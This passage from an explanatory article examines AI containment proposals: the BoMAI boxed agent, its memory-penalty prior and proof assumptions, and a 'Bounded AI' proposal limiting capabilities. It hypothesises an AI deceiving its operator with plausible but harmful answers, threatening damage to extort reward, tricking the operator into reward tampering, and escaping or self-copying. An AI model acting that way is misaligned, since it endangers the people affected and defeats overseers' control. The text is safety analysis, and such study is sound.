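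The argument also leaves BoMAI free to seek power inside the room, where the operator is. It has a reason to give answers that seem correct to the operator, even if they aren't. Cohen and colleagues don't regard such deception as dangerous, because people can find the mistakes and try again, for example by asking in the next episode for the best argument against a proposal. This seems too optimistic if BoMAI proposes a drug that looks right to the operator but harms patients years later.

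BoMAI might also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues answer that it can act outside only through the operator, so the operator could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving. This works if the operator knows which of their actions would serve BoMAI's plan, or is willing to do nothing at all.

### What the proof has to assume

Even if changing the outside world can't increase BoMAI's reward, BoMAI might still try unless it believes this, and it starts without knowing how the world works. It might come to think that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the number the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the stored number. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both theories fit the evidence equally well.

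Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that uses ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1. A theory that needs ten extra cells starts with about a thousandth of the weight if β is ½, and a ten-billionth if β is 0.1. Theories can use unlimited memory for what happens between episodes, so BoMAI can still learn about the wider world. Cohen and colleagues hope that a theory in which outside events affect the current reward will need extra memory to keep track of them.

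The proof that BoMAI becomes unambitious depends on several conditions:

- The true description of the world is among the theories BoMAI considers. To make this likely, its list has to be enormous.
- Any sufficiently accurate theory that gives BoMAI a reason to interfere outside uses more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer, and nothing BoMAI does can affect the outside while the door is closed.

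The assumption about memory is the least familiar. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) looked for evidence for it in a public ranking of AI programs that had learned to control simulated objects such as pendulums and walking robots. For ten simulated worlds, they compared the number of quantities that described the world with the size of the smallest neural network that did better than average. Worlds with more quantities generally needed larger networks, from 20 units across for a world with two quantities to 400 and 1,600 for two worlds with 24. But a world with three quantities needed only 8 units. Cohen and colleagues present this as preliminary evidence. A closer test would compare a world with a larger one that contains it, just as the outside world contains the room.

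If the conditions hold and β is small enough, BoMAI will probably reach a point after which it never has a reason to interfere outside. The proof doesn't establish when this happens. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would be safe earlier too, because it would soon learn that opening the door stops the reward, probably well before it understood enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. They also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions.

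Nobody could run BoMAI as described, since it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. But it shows that, in theory, a very capable agent doesn't have to want power over the world, even if it understands how to get it.

### Bounding abilities instead

*Bounded AI might be viable*, written by Mateusz at the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, proposes limiting what the AI is able to do. A Bounded AI would be strong in the abilities its work requires and weak in those that would be dangerous in combination with them. Its effects could be large, but they would have to stay within a chosen domain of application, obey certain limits there, and be easy for people to interrupt.

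This domain is a kind of work, such as medical research, not a volume of space. For example, an AI laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs would need to understand scientific papers and design experiments. Its designers would not allow it to become good at persuading people or copying itself to other computers. They would also check each experiment before the assistant ran it, and would test promising drugs on animals and people.

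Unlike the five-cubic-foot plan, Bounded AI allows the assistant to think about the whole world, so long as it lacks the skills to do much harm there. Unlike BoMAI, it also allows the assistant to want things outside its domain. If the assistant decided it needed a rival laboratory's equipment, safety would depend on the assistant being unable to get the equipment.

The proposal works only if people can separate useful abilities from dangerous ones. Mateusz cites AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a narrow AI that has been very useful without being able to cause a global catastrophe by itself. Mateusz also points to odd gaps in the abilities of general models in early 2025. For example, one model answered doctoral-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses well. Such gaps are a poor basis for safety, because nobody designed them to keep people safe and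 general models have improved greatly since then.

Mateusz accepts that the separation is difficult in many valuable fields, including software engineering and medicine. A programmer who can find every security hole in a company's software can also break into it. The article rules out automating AI safety research as a whole, because people don't understand the field well enough to limit the effects, but it doesn't rule out smaller tasks that people can check.

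The article describes, perhaps not entirely seriously, training a scientific AI only on texts translated into Sumerian, a language that died out thousands of years ago. A weaker AI would translate its answers into English, but only those about medicine. The scientific AI would find it hard to manipulate anyone directly, and if it escaped, its Sumerian messages on the internet would be easy to notice. But the translator would still pass on a medical answer even if the drug it described was a poison.
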